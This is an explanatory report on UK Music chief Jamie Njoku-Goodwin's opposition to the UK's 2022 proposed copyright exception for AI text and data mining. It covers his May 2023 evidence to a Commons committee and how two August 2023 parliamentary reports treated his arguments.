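# Jamie Njoku-Goodwin's and UK Music's evidence to Parliament on AI and copyright, 2022–2024

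## The 2022 copyright proposal and UK Music's campaign against it

In June 2022 the UK government announced that it would change copyright law so that AI developers could copy protected works, including songs, without the owners' permission. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, then chief executive of UK Music, the umbrella trade body for the British music industry, led the industry's campaign against the plan. Ministers dropped the plan in February 2023. He put his case on AI to MPs in person after that, on 10 May 2023, at a hearing for the *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* inquiry (2023) by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. That August a different committee quoted one of his newspaper articles in a report.

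Before running UK Music, Njoku-Goodwin was a special adviser, a political appointee who works directly for a minister, at the culture and health departments. UK Music represents organisations rather than individual musicians, and its *Music Industry Chiefs Urge Culture Secretary To Ditch “Dangerous and Damaging” Artificial Intelligence Plan* (2022) names ten of them. They represent record labels (the BPI and the Association of Independent Music), publishers, songwriters, performers, managers and studio producers, and two of them, PPL and PRS for Music, collect royalties. All ten opposed the 2022 plan, although these groups often disagree about money. For example, the Ivors Academy's *Written evidence (CRF0038)* to a Lords inquiry describes the songwriters' campaign with the Musicians' Union to reform streaming, which the big labels resisted.

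### How a committee gathers evidence

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that holds inquiries and publishes reports. It invites written evidence, publishes what it accepts under reference numbers, and takes oral evidence by questioning witnesses at recorded hearings. The government replies to the reports but does not have to follow their recommendations.

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee received more than sixty written submissions and held six evidence sessions for *Connected tech* (2023), the report that later quoted Njoku-Goodwin. The report's footnotes cite those submissions alongside articles from *Forbes* and the *Financial Times*. A person's words can therefore appear in a committee report even if that person never sent the committee anything.

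### What the law allowed

Under UK law, copying a protected work requires permission from the rights holder, the person or company that owns the copyright, unless an exception applies. Text and data mining (TDM) means using computers to analyse large collections of works or data for patterns. Developers rely on it to train AI models, which means adjusting them using a large body of examples. SCL's *UK government issues response to consultation about AI and IP* (2022), a summary from a society of technology lawyers, explains that TDM software has to copy copyrighted works to extract the facts, trends and concepts in them, even though nobody owns those facts, trends and concepts.

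Parliament had made one copyright exception for text and data mining in 2014. Section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 permits it only for non-commercial research. The researcher must already have lawful access to the material, for example through a subscription, and must acknowledge the source where practical. A publisher cannot use a contract to forbid mining that the section permits. Anyone mining for profit generally needed a licence from the rights holder, usually for a fee.

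### From a call for views to an exception "for any purpose"

The Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright, first asked for opinions on AI between September and November 2020. The UK Government's *Government response to call for views on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2021) summarised 92 replies. Most copyright owners wanted voluntary licensing, and many objected to any exception for commercial text and data mining. Technology firms, entrepreneurs and researchers said that start-ups might be unable to afford licences, and that developers limited to licensed works would train on whatever was available rather than what was most useful. Ministers promised to consult on "improved licensing or copyright exceptions".

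The UK Government's consultation *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* ran from October 2021 to January 2022. The options were to leave the law unchanged or to make one of four changes of varying extent.

| Choice | Mining allowed without a licence | Could the rights holder refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Non-commercial research | Only for other uses |
| Option 1: better licensing | Non-commercial research | Only for other uses |
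| Option 2: wider research exception | Research, including commercial research | Only for other uses |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | Any purpose | Yes, by opting out |
| Option 4: exception without opt-out | Any purpose | No |

The IPO received 88 submissions, and on 28 June 2022 the government chose the option its officials had described in the consultation as "the least favourable to rights holders". The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP* outcome page promised a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which would allow copying for mining "for any purpose" without the owner's permission, and named lawful access as a safeguard. *UK Government will introduce a new text and data mining copyright exception* (2022), a commentary on the specialist law blog The IPKat, explained that rights holders would no longer be able to charge for UK mining licences, or avoid the exception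 by contract or by opting out.

Ministers' two main reasons for the proposal were the cost of licences to people who use mining software and competition with other countries. Cooke (2022), in *UK Music calls proposed data mining copyright exception "dangerous and damaging"*, reported that the government pointed to exceptions in the European Union, Japan and Singapore, and to the American doctrine of fair use, which might also cover mining. Britain could write its own rules after leaving the EU, and in its press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, the UK Government spoke of making the country a "location of choice" for AI development. George Freeman, the science minister, endorsed the plan in the same release.

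### "Music laundering"

UK Music replied on 6 July 2022 with a letter from Njoku-Goodwin to the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, that was mostly about economics. He wrote that before the pandemic, music had contributed £5.8 billion to the economy, generated £2.9 billion in exports and provided almost 200,000 jobs, and he credited much of that success to strong copyright law. He said UK Music supported a bigger AI sector, provided the government did not build it by taking away the tools that let music businesses innovate. He also appealed to Dorries, a novelist, as someone who knew the value of copyright "from personal experience".

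Commenting on the letter, Njoku-Goodwin said the proposals "would give the green light to music laundering". He meant that a company could train a model on other people's music without permission and sell what came out as new. He also made the argument in a comment article for *The Times*' Red Box politics section. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee quoted the article a year later. Neither the article nor the letter was evidence to a committee. UK Music had also made formal submissions on AI and intellectual property, but these went to the IPO, in 2020 and 2022, and to the World Intellectual Property Organisation, a United Nations agency, in 2020.

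Njoku-Goodwin made his fullest statement that December in an article for the Musicians' Union's magazine, *UK Music Chief Outlines Threat To Music Of Text And Data Mining* (Njoku-Goodwin, 2022). He wrote that some musicians might gladly license their work to an AI firm, but that the choice had to be theirs. Without that choice, he argued, the exception would mean "a huge transfer of value from Abbey Road to Silicon Valley". He asked every union member to write to their MP.

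Njoku-Goodwin also wrote that the IPO had carried out no impact assessment. The government's consultation page lists one among the documents of October 2021, so his claim can be true only of the final plan. His wider claim, that nobody had shown what the exception would be worth, has better support. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked in February 2023 how much the exception would add to the economy, Freeman gave no figure and admitted to "a slight lack of data" about which parts of the market were working.

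The second charge was that the IPO had misdescribed other countries' laws. Njoku-Goodwin made the same points as UK Music's legal consultant, Florian Koempel, whose questions and answers UK Music (2022) had published in November. One was that Germany lets rights holders opt out. This comparison is sound and damaging, since the IPO had considered an opt-out and rejected it. Koempel thought only Singapore had anything as broad as the British plan, and noted that this had not made Singapore a world leader in AI. He was less convincing on the United States. He described fair use as a narrow allowance that benefits, for instance, people with visual impairments, but American courts apply it case by case and have accepted the mass scanning of books for a search engine. He also read the Japanese exception far more narrowly than the IPO, which had offered it as a model for option 4.

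Koempel also raised a legal objection based on the "three-step test" in international copyright treaties. Under this test, an exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. An exception for any purpose, with no opt-out, seems hard to call a special case, but no court had to decide because the government never drafted the law. Despite the praise for Germany's safeguard, UK Music (2023) opposed any exception for machine learning, "even with an opt out option", in a July 2023 position paper.

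### One song catalogue under both sets of rules

For example, a developer might want to sell a service that produces songs on request, and need ten thousand recordings to train it.

Under existing law, the developer makes copies of those recordings when it loads them onto its servers. Section 29A does not apply, because the purpose is commercial. A separate exception for temporary copies applies only if the copies have no economic significance of their own, which would be hard to argue for a training collection. The developer therefore needs licences for both the song and the recording, which are separate copyrights and often have different owners. Any of these owners can set a price or refuse a licence.

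The service then sells the output. The owner of an existing song can sue if a generated track reproduces a substantial part of it, but not if the track only borrows its style, because copyright does not protect style. So for most of what the service sells, the original musicians can expect payment only from the training licence.

The 2022 plan would have removed that point. The developer would still have needed lawful access to the recordings, for example by buying downloads. It could then have copied and analysed all ten thousand, and the owners could not have refused or charged extra. A generated track that came too close to a real song would presumably still have infringed copyright, because the government said it was preserving wider copyright protection.

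Njoku-Goodwin's claim that companies would get back catalogues "without any compensation" was therefore too strong, because rights holders could still have charged for access. How much they could have earned this way would have depended on what counted as lawful access. If an ordinary listener's subscription at £10 a month had been enough, the compensation would have been close to nothing. Gill Dennis of the law firm Pinsent Masons (2022) warned that the change could have "unintended consequences" if rights holders responded by withholding access to their works. A musician who earns a living by being heard could hardly do that, though a database publisher might.

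The government's better argument is that copyright law is territorial, so a developer who disliked British terms could do the copying in a country with looser ones. Britain would then lose the developer, and musicians still wouldn't receive a licence fee. In 2022, UK Music mostly responded by denying that such countries were common.

### The Lords report

Meanwhile, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was holding an inquiry into the creative industries called "A creative future". UK Music made a written submission, which its website lists among its 2022 consultation responses as "Creative Future Submission". It is unclear whether the committee's report cites this document, and there is no known record of Njoku-Goodwin giving oral evidence to the inquiry. Other groups also submitted evidence, including the Ivors Academy and the Creative Rights Alliance, a coalition of trade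 associations and unions (*Written evidence (CRF0014)*). Their evidence cannot be attributed to UK Music, even where a group was one of its members.

The report, "At risk: our creative future", came out on 17 January 2023. Complete Music Update's *UK creative industries welcome new report from House Of Lords committee* (2023) quoted the report's recommendation that the IPO's proposals were "misguided and should be paused immediately". The peers argued that international businesses could scrape other people's content and profit from it without paying the creator. This was also UK Music's central argument, though the peers did not use its slogan. Publishers and artists were making the same argument, so the similarity does not prove that the peers took it from UK Music. The peers asked only for a pause, while UK Music wanted the plan rejected.

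### Withdrawal, and a second opening

Two weeks later, on 1 February 2023, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney led a Westminster Hall debate on AI and creative workers' rights. MPs in these debates get a minister's reply but do not vote on any action, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property rights for creative workers*. Freeman told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". The Labour MP John Spellar asked whether that was now government policy. Freeman said that he and the media minister, Julia Lopez, agreed on it, but that he could not formally confirm it until other ministers had signed it off.

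His account of how the plan went wrong deserves some scepticism. He said it was published after he left the government, but he resigned in July 2022, and the press release of 28 June quotes him as science minister, calling the new rules "a catalyst for our innovators to flourish". He also said the proposals had drawn a response that ministers "did not hear when they were being drafted", although the government's summary of March 2021 had recorded copyright owners' concerns about commercial mining. He did not reject the whole idea. He said researchers were struggling to find whom to ask for permission to use material on the open internet, and he thought that problem was still worth pursuing.

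UK Music (2023) presented the announcement as the result of "months of campaigning", and Njoku-Goodwin said he was delighted to be rid of the policy. The campaign plainly mattered. Freeman spoke of a "huge response" and of a meeting the day before with a cross-party group of parliamentarians, but he did not single out UK Music's campaign.

The list of MPs UK Music thanked reveals more about how its arguments spread. In *Cross-Party MPs Support Against Copyright Exception Leads To Key Ministerial Announcement* (2023), UK Music thanked MPs who had "worked closely" with it against the plan, including Kevin Brennan and Damian Green. Both were on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee when it agreed its AI report that July, and Brennan joined the other committee as a guest to hear Njoku-Goodwin in May. A list of evidence does not record that kind of contact with MPs.

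In March 2023, about six weeks after Freeman abandoned the copyright proposal, Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, published a review of how Britain should regulate digital technologies. He recommended that the government enable the mining of available data, text and images as input to AI, and rely on existing copyright law to police the output. This was close to the abandoned proposal. The government accepted the recommendation and asked the IPO to produce a code of practice on access to copyright works, keeping legislation as an option if the two industries could not agree. In April Olney tabled a parliamentary motion urging ministers to make sure the code did not undermine creative workers' rights (UK Parliament, 2023).

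## What Njoku-Goodwin told MPs on 10 May 2023

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee devoted this hearing of its AI governance inquiry to the creative industries. Njoku-Goodwin appeared alongside Paul Fleming, general secretary of Equity, the union for actors and other performers. Hayleigh Bosher, who taught intellectual property law at Brunel University, and Coran Darling, a lawyer at the firm DLA Piper, gave evidence after them. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is the full transcript, in which Njoku-Goodwin and Fleming answered Q327 to Q373.

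Two MPs declared interests. Tracey Crouch had been a minister at the culture department while Njoku-Goodwin was its special adviser. Kevin Brennan, a guest from the Culture, Media and Sport Committee, had accepted hospitality from UK Music and belonged to the Musicians' Union, the Ivors Academy and PRS for Music, all members of UK Music. Despite these ties, Brennan later asked Njoku-Goodwin one of the most awkward questions of the morning.

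### Permission before training

Njoku-Goodwin first distinguished two uses of AI (Q329). Music companies already used assistive tools, for instance to spot copyright infringement or study audiences, and he was happy with those. His concern was generative AI, which produces new music after training on existing songs, but he did not object to the product itself. If a developer asked permission and agreed terms with the rights holder, he said, "that is fine" (Q343).

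Fleming worried more about lost work. He said radio adverts for windscreens had given Equity's members a steady income, but computers were now making such adverts from a mash-up of voices (Q327). More than 60% of his members expected AI to affect their work, rising to more than 90% among audio artists (Q337). Licensing the training recordings might earn those actors some money, but it would not restore the lost work.

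Njoku-Goodwin wanted the law to apply at the training stage because, once a generated track is online, rights holders have to find every copy and get it taken down. Someone had described this to him the day before as "chasing butterflies in a field" (Q342). He argued that if developers had to get permission first, it would be much easier to tell whether a finished track was legitimate (Q343). His argument about enforcement is sound, at least against developers who train their models in Britain, but no MP asked him about those who train abroad.

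Bosher thought existing law already supported his position. If developers did not need a licence to train on protected works, she said, the government would have had no reason to propose an exception (Q380). Her argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since governments sometimes legislate just to remove doubt. Darling agreed that existing law worked up to a point, but wanted regulators or the courts to clarify it (Q377–378). Bosher saw the photo agency Getty Images' lawsuit against the AI company Stability AI as a test case that might clarify the law (Q403). The case did not settle the question, because Getty dropped its claim about training before the High Court ruled in November 2025.

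### Whether songwriters do the same thing

Brennan asked how Ed Sheeran and his co-writer Amy Wadge, who had absorbed the songs of the past and might write something similar without infringing copyright, differed from an AI trained on old music (Q340). "The former have souls," Njoku-Goodwin replied, admitting that this was flippant. He then said more seriously that songwriters draw on their culture, their view of the world and their own choices, while AI produces "a very clever mash-up" of what people have already made. Another member, Aaron Bell, later said this sounded a little like "special pleading" (Q361).

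Bell had a point, but Njoku-Goodwin could have given a better answer that followed from his own argument about training. A songwriter who listens to a record does not copy it, whereas a developer who loads it onto a server does. The music industry has since made this argument more clearly. In 2026 the MPA, the music publishers' trade body, praised a Lords committee for rejecting the idea that AI learns like a human and for recognising that training involves "perfect digital copies".

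Graham Stringer asked whether it was true that AI could only make a mash-up of earlier works. "That is my understanding," said Njoku-Goodwin (Q344). This was already wrong as a general claim about AI. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play Go and chess better than any human without studying human games. Music generators learn from human work, but they don't paste clips together. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it can predict how music continues. The model can then produce sequences that appear in none of the songs it learned from. It can also reproduce parts of some songs almost exactly, which gives rights holders a real grievance.

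Njoku-Goodwin later said that generative AI would never have come up with "The Rite of Spring" or "Bohemian Rhapsody" (Q362), but Bell was not so sure (Q363). Njoku-Goodwin's argument did not depend on AI being unable to produce original work, because original output does not excuse a developer who copies protected recordings without permission.

Stringer also raised the hypothetical case of a developer who pays ordinary musicians to record every note on every instrument, then tells an AI with information about what goes into a Beatles song to write new ones (Q345). Njoku-Goodwin said the machine would still only be finding patterns and reproducing them. Stringer replied that it would then not be stealing from anyone, though it might still put UK Music's members out of work (Q346).

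Whether Njoku-Goodwin's objection applies depends on how the AI learned what goes into a Beatles song. If it learned from the band's recordings, the developer had to copy them, and the objection applies. If it learned from Bach, Stringer's other example, or from rules a musicologist wrote down, the developer may have copied nothing protected. Bosher confirmed that copyright does not cover a genre or an idea (Q382). So Stringer was right that a lawful AI could still take musicians' work, and Njoku-Goodwin had no remedy for that.

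### The mistake about intention

Njoku-Goodwin said that for something to count legally as copied, "it is necessary to show intention", and that someone who did not mean to copy could not be sued (Q346). He then argued that developers plainly intended to copy, because they chose to feed works into their systems.

He was wrong about the law. Copying a protected work without permission is primary infringement, and the owner does not have to prove that the copier meant to infringe. People who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a work was in copyright may not have to pay damages, but they have still infringed. Knowledge matters more in secondary infringement, which includes selling or importing copies that someone else made. Bosher gave MPs the correct rule later that morning: "Not knowing is not a defence" (Q387). In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*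 (2025), the minister Feryal Clark wrote that copying protected material infringes copyright unless the copier has a licence or an existing exception applies.

He may have been thinking of disputes between songwriters, where the claimant must show that the second song derives from the first, since two people can write similar tunes independently. But the copying can be subconscious.

The mistake would have helped AI companies. Darling believed that most of those that had used protected content did so through ignorance or misunderstanding rather than malice (Q386). If infringement required intention, some of them would have had a defence.

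### "I do not think of music as data"

Clark, the committee's chair, asked whether music really differed from text, since computers already analysed large numbers of published documents to extract useful information (Q331). Njoku-Goodwin, a former adviser at the health department, answered that he thought mining health records could be "absolutely transformative", given proper privacy protection. But he said a song was somebody's creation and property, and complained that reviews of technology policy kept treating it as one more kind of data (Q357).

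He was right that a single rule would be crude. Health records raise questions mainly about privacy, so a rule that suits them may not suit songs. But Clark had asked about documents, and Njoku-Goodwin didn't say what should happen to those. A scientific article is also somebody's creation and usually in copyright, so under his distinction between data and creative work it would count as creative work, like a song. Yet mining thousands of articles may be as useful to medicine as mining patient records.

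When Crouch asked whether the 2022 exception might come back, Fleming said it would be foolish to be confident it would not (Q355–356). Njoku-Goodwin repeated his "music laundering" charge and added that the AI sector "as a whole" had not asked for the exception (Q356).

Bosher supported him, saying that only a handful of the 88 responses to the government's consultation had chosen option 4, the broad exception that ministers adopted, and that those came from research libraries and archives (Q389). IBM and Siemens had not asked for anything so broad, because it would have applied to their own data too (Q390). But Bosher was not a neutral observer. In *Written evidence* to the same inquiry, she argued that no exception covered AI training and that none should.

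The Intellectual Property Office's outcome page lists responses from the creative industries, technology, pharmaceuticals, academia and other sectors, but not which option each sector preferred. Besides the written responses, more than 60 people joined roundtable discussions and the government spoke to AI providers and entrepreneurs, according to *Patents and AI*, a summary by the law firm Potter Clarkson. Technology firms had already raised the cost of licences as an issue in the 2020 call for views. Njoku-Goodwin's careful wording, "as a whole", is therefore probably fair, but it doesn't follow that developers were content with the existing law.

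### Who would grant the licences

Njoku-Goodwin wanted each rights holder to decide whether to license a work and at what price. Before the hearing he had asked UK Music's members whether any technology company had approached them for a licence to train AI, and he had found no evidence that any had (Q348). He allowed that some companies might not understand how music licensing worked. The lack of requests helped his case, because nobody could claim that licensing had failed before companies had tried it. Record companies have since signed licences with AI music firms, so such deals were at least possible.

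Clark asked why UK Music did not write an agreement itself if it was unhappy that none existed (Q369). Njoku-Goodwin replied that this was "a matter of individual rights". He said one musician might refuse while another gladly accepted, and neither UK Music nor the government should set the rate (Q370). He said the industry was "absolutely set against" compulsory licensing, under which owners must allow a use in return for a set payment.

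Njoku-Goodwin's reply was right about UK Music itself, which doesn't own its members' songs and would risk breaking competition law if it fixed prices for competing companies. But he made music licensing sound more individual than it is. PRS for Music and PPL already license whole catalogues to broadcasters, shops and pubs, often at standard rates. Brennan pointed out that such organisations might handle AI licences too. Without them, a developer who wanted 10,000 recordings might have to negotiate with thousands of owners.

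The owner is often not the musician. Njoku-Goodwin described a performer's decision whether to let an AI use their work as "completely my choice" (Q343), but where a record label owns the recording, the choice may belong to the label. Bosher reminded the committee that creators and rights holders "are not always the same person" (Q393), and she shared Bell's worry that settlements would reward large companies and famous artists more than everyone else (Q404). Fleming preferred collective bargaining, with the companies that hire performers rather than with AI developers (Q359).

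Bell asked Njoku-Goodwin whether all 10,000 people should get a share of the money if an AI had learned from their 10,000 works and its new pop song resembled none of those works in particular (Q361). Njoku-Goodwin said only that there would be a commercial agreement. That would let the parties decide the payment, but it doesn't establish whether the payment would be worth having. Suppose a service earned £10 million a year and paid a tenth of it to the owners of its training music. Each recording would earn £100 a year if there were 10,000 of them, but only 10p if there were ten million. A licence would give musicians control over their work in either case, but noticeable income only in the first.

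Bell then suggested that there might be enough music out of copyright, or already signed away, to train an AI without the rest, so a very minor artist would gain nothing by being left out (Q362). Njoku-Goodwin asked, "In which case, why is there even an exception to copyright?" This was a good reply, because if the free music were good enough, developers would not need a change in the law to use the rest. The free material is also more limited than Bell implied. A modern recording of Bach is in copyright even though the compositions are not. In the UK, recordings released before 1963 are generally free to copy, although the songs on them may still be protected. Those recordings would be a poor training set for a company that wants to generate current pop.

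Still, Bell's question points to the same gap as Stringer's. The developer of a good enough model trained only on free music would owe UK Music's members nothing, yet the model could compete with them.

Bell also wondered whether it was already too late, as it had been when the file-sharing service Napster broke the old business model for recorded music (Q360). Njoku-Goodwin answered that the technology was still at an early stage and the industry was trying to keep up. He expected the government's planned talks on a code of practice to produce "some sort of solution" (Q359), but could not say what it would be.

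### A record of what went in

Asked for a single recommendation, Fleming said Britain should ratify the Beijing treaty, an international agreement on the rights of audiovisual performers that it had signed but not brought into force. Njoku-Goodwin asked the committee to embed the principles of copyright, and said specifically that AI developers should have to keep a record of the works they used in training (Q365). He said much of the regulation that might come later would be impossible without such records.

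He had told Crouch that lawyers in an ordinary dispute over a song argue about whether the defendant ever heard the earlier song, but that with an AI they could look at the database (Q353). Record keeping would help an owner prove that a developer had used a song without permission, which at present can be almost impossible to show from outside.

The database would do less to prove that a generated track infringes. If a model had trained on nearly every commercial recording, the database would contain nearly every claimant's song, and the court would still have to decide whether the track reproduced a substantial part of the claimant's song. Njoku-Goodwin also didn't say who could see the records, and a private log would be of little use to a songwriter who didn't know whether to sue.

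He told MPs that China's draft rules on generative AI would make companies respect copyright and keep adequate records, and that it would be strange if China were more transparent and more protective of private property than Britain (Q354). Crouch said she did not know whether to feel admiring or surprised. He was comparing a draft with a British code that nobody had yet written, though it was a good debating point. China's draft also required AI output to reflect "core socialist values", so its rules on what went into a model were partly a way to control its output.

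UK Music did not publicise the recommendation that day. The news story it published after the hearing (UK Music, 2023) quotes only his opening answer, about permission and the two kinds of AI, and does not mention record keeping.

### Voices and likenesses

Copyright protects songs and recordings, but not the sound of a singer's voice. Njoku-Goodwin illustrated the problem with a case from the 1980s. Ford wanted Bette Midler for an advert. When she refused, the advert used a singer who sounded like her, and Midler sued (Q333). He said she could do so because the United States, unlike Britain, has personality rights, which give people legal control over the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness.

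The example was well chosen, perhaps better than he realised. Ford's advertising agency had a licence for the song from its copyright owner, but this did not protect Midler from having her voice imitated. She won because a federal appeals court held in 1988 that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful under Californian law. The licensing system that Njoku-Goodwin wanted for AI would not protect singers from imitation either, which is why he needed this second demand. His description of American law was a little too simple, since protection varied from state to state.

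In Britain a singer might sue for passing off, which means misleading the public into thinking that she made or endorsed something. Bosher thought Drake and The Weeknd, whom an AI track had imitated that spring, might succeed with such a claim if they were in Britain (Q382). But she called such cases long, complicated and risky, and agreed that they would not help "the little guys" (Q383–384).

She also said that if Parliament created an image right, it should not assume that the right would go to whoever owned the copyright, and it would have to consider whether people could waive it (Q393–394). This matters to UK Music's members because a singer could otherwise gain control of her voice and then sign it away in her next recording contract. Njoku-Goodwin called for a conversation about personality rights (Q336) but did not say who should own them. Britain has been slow to have that conversation.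 *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, a 2026 note from the law firm Wiggin, reports that the government planned to consult that summer on unauthorised digital copies of people's likenesses.

### No pause, and nothing in writing

Clark ended by asking about the open letter in which Elon Musk and others had called for a pause in AI training. Njoku-Goodwin rejected a general pause. He said people would have thought it mad to pause the internet 20 years earlier, but that some areas of AI probably did need to go more slowly (Q373). Fleming thought it naive to expect a pause to work worldwide. Both men instead wanted AI companies to follow rules.

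Crouch asked whether changing the Copyright Act would need primary legislation, meaning a new Act of Parliament, or could be done more quickly through secondary legislation, which ministers make under existing powers. Njoku-Goodwin promised to check and write to the committee (Q368). The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's correspondence page for the inquiry has only two letters, both between the committee and the technology secretary in November 2023, so either he never sent his letter or the committee did not publish it.

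There is no sign of written evidence from UK Music either. The committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), lists 103 written submissions, including ones from Equity, the Publishers Association and the Alliance for Intellectual Property, but none from UK Music. UK Music's list of its submissions has none to this inquiry, though it includes a 2023 response to the Competition and Markets Authority's review of AI.

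The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave 25 November 2022 as the official deadline for submissions, more than five months before the hearing. But it was willing to take late ones, and published one from the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance that criticised the government for withdrawing the exception, which ministers did not do until February 2023. UK Music could probably have sent something after the hearing, including a correction on intention. As far as the published record shows, its only contribution to the inquiry was what Njoku-Goodwin said that morning.

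## What the Commons committees took up in August 2023

Two Commons committees published reports on AI within a day of each other in August 2023. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which had questioned Njoku-Goodwin in May, quoted him three times and recommended none of the specific measures he had asked for. The Culture, Media and Sport Committee took no evidence from him for its report, but its recommendations came much closer to what he wanted.

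### The committee that heard him

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, on 31 August. The report set out twelve "challenges" for AI regulation, the eighth of which was copyright. The committee wrote that policy "must establish the rights of the originators of this content" and that those rights must be enforced.

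The committee explained the challenge in four paragraphs, three of which drew on Njoku-Goodwin's evidence. It quoted his principle that using someone else's work requires permission, his description of developers feeding songs into an AI and making money from the results, and his statement that he had no evidence of companies asking for a licence to train AI. It also cited another of his answers (Q341) in a footnote to its statement that ministers had withdrawn the 2022 exception after criticism from the creative industries.

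The committee stretched his evidence in one place. It wrote that "representatives of the creative industries" hoped for a solution with the AI sector, potentially a licensing framework, and cited Q350. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, only Njoku-Goodwin answers that question. Fleming, the other representative on the panel, asked instead for agreements with the companies that hire actors. "Framework" also loosely describes what Njoku-Goodwin defended, a separate deal with each rights holder, though he had used the word himself (Q359). According to Copyright Agency's *UK Parliamentary report urges copyright licensing framework for AI* (2024), the committee's final report the following May asked ministers to broker a solution based on a licensing framework.

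In August 2023 the committee only described the dispute. It presented Njoku-Goodwin's side and then the opposing one, quoting the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance's complaint that dropping the exception stopped Britain from "capitalising on" the benefits of AI. Its only recommendation covering copyright, in paragraph 88, was that the government should address all twelve challenges. A minister could have claimed to follow that advice by either strengthening licensing or writing a new exception.

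The law firm Bird & Bird's *UK parliamentary committees highlight ongoing copyright challenges for AI policy* fairly describes the report as "high-level". It is an interim report that lists problems, so it doesn't reject anyone's solution. The copyright passage's omission of record keeping is more telling, because that was the specific duty Njoku-Goodwin had asked for.

In its passage on open-source software, the committee noted that OpenAI had declined to disclose how it built the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Njoku-Goodwin had complained in May that nobody outside the company knew what had gone into ChatGPT (Q352). The committee treated OpenAI's secrecy as part of a debate about whether publishing a model's workings helps innovation or helps criminals. It did not connect that secrecy to songwriters' inability to find out whether a developer has copied their work.

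The committee also largely passed over his other request, for a conversation about personality rights. Under its "misrepresentation" challenge, it quotes Fleming on faked videos and discusses elections and bank fraud, but does not mention singers' voices. On the proposed pause in AI development, the MPs were "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". This was closer to Fleming's objection that a pause would not work worldwide than to Njoku-Goodwin's comparison with the internet.

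The report was also out of date on one point when it appeared. The committee agreed the text on 19 July and wrote that it expected a draft of the government's code of practice on copyright and AI by the end of that month. No draft had come out by 31 August.

### The committee that read him in the newspaper

The House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee published *Connected tech: AI and creative technology* on 30 August. Its inquiry had begun in May 2022, a month before the government announced the copyright exception, and was originally about internet-connected devices such as smart speakers and toys. The 58 listed written submissions reflect that focus, and include ones from Amazon, the consumer group Which?, the domestic abuse charity Refuge and several groups worried about electromagnetic radiation. The list includes no submission from UK Music or any other music trade body,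 and the list of witnesses doesn't include Njoku-Goodwin or anyone else from UK Music. The last hearing took place on 31 January 2023, more than three months before he spoke to the other committee.

UK Music had no obvious reason to write to an inquiry about smart speakers. But as the subject widened, the committee had to assess a copyright proposal with very little evidence from people who dealt in copyright. Its report relies on three witnesses for the proposal's effect on creative work:

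- Svana Gisla, the producer of ABBA Voyage, a concert show with digital versions of the band, called the exception "terrible". She said artists had a hard enough time surviving without having to compete against computers.
- Yiyun Kang, a digital artist, did not "personally love the idea" but thought most countries might adopt it. She was more interested in where the limits would be.
- Matthew Cole, a researcher at the Fairwork Project, which studies working conditions in the digital economy, objected to large corporations mining art or music for profit without sharing the profits with the people who made it. He thought a public archive was a different question.

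All three had reservations, but in the passages the committee used, none made Njoku-Goodwin's argument that a developer must get permission first. Parliament could answer Cole's objection without requiring permission, by letting developers copy whatever they liked and making them pay musicians a fixed share of their revenue. That would be a form of compulsory licensing, which Njoku-Goodwin had rejected.

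The committee took a statement closer to the industry's position from the press. In paragraph 25 of its report, it says that "last year" Njoku-Goodwin described the plans as a "green light to music laundering", and it gives his explanation of the phrase. It cites the source, his *Times* article of 6 July 2022, only in a footnote, so a reader who skips the footnote could easily mistake his words for evidence to the inquiry.

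The committee could have quoted Njoku-Goodwin's testimony instead. It kept collecting material after its hearings ended, and the footnotes cite a newspaper story from 21 May 2023 and a web page that staff consulted on 10 July. Kevin Brennan, one of its members, was present when Njoku-Goodwin gave evidence. The committee also cited evidence from another inquiry, a submission that Equity had made to the House of Lords.

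One argument from the May hearing did get into the report, but the committee quoted Sir Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music, rather than Njoku-Goodwin. Njoku-Goodwin had told MPs that it would be strange if China showed more respect for copyright and private property than Britain. The newspaper story of 21 May reported that Grainge had told the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, much the same thing. One may have taken the line from the other, or it may have been common in the industry.

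The committee's account of the opposing case was also thin. It took the developers' arguments about licence costs and looser rules abroad from the government's consultation document, and added an example from Kang. The electronics company LG had donated 18 display panels to the Royal College of Art, and in return could use winning students' work for five years. The committee cited this as a sign of how much technology companies needed creative material. But LG had given something of value for the right to use the work, so the example shows that a technology company could get creative material under a system of permission.

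### Comparing the requests

| Njoku-Goodwin's position | Interim report on AI governance | *Connected tech* |
|---|---|---|
| No broad mining exception | Describes both sides | Recommends against one (paragraph 31) |
| A licence before training | Reports the industry's hopes | Ministers should make clear that licences are required (31) |
| Compulsory record keeping | No recommendation | Ministers should "consider" transparency and redress (32) |
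| Each rights holder agrees terms | No recommendation | Ministers should review arrangements with collecting bodies and trade bodies (31) |
| A debate on personality rights | Names misrepresentation as a challenge | Better protection for likenesses, with the Beijing Treaty as a minimum (61) |

The Culture, Media and Sport Committee agreed with Njoku-Goodwin most clearly about the existing rules, which it said in paragraph 30 strike "an appropriate balance". In paragraph 31 it recommended against a "broad" exception, but UK Music opposed narrower ones too. The committee did not say whether it would accept a narrower exception, although its insistence on licences suggests that it would have been reluctant.

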